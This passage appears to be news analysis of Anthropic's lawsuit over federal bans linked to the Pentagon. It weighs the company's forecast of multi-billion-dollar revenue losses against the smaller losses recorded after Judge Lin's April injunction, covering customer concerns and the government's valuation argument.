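For its lawsuit, Anthropic estimated that it might lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected to the Pentagon. It put the possible loss to its total 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". In making these forecasts, Anthropic assumed that the government's measures would stand in full and that it could no longer do any business with federal agencies or defense contractors.

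Lin's injunction took effect on April 2, just under five weeks after Trump and Hegseth announced the bans, and only the Section 4713 designation remained in force. So the estimate may have been a reasonable guess about the full ban, but it doesn't measure what Anthropic actually lost.

The losses documented in the August ruling were much smaller. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which shows that the damage spread beyond defense. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. The customers' concerns are not evidence that they canceled contracts, though some may have bought less than they would have otherwise.

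Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon, made in July 2025, was worth at most $200 million, while the losses the company feared were forecast in the billions. The main danger to Anthropic was Hegseth's secondary boycott.

The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen anyway, but the ban could still have harmed the company. Investors value a company on all the business they expect it to do, so its valuation can rise while it loses defense work. Lin also pointed out that Anthropic did well while her injunction was protecting it from most of what the government had tried to do.
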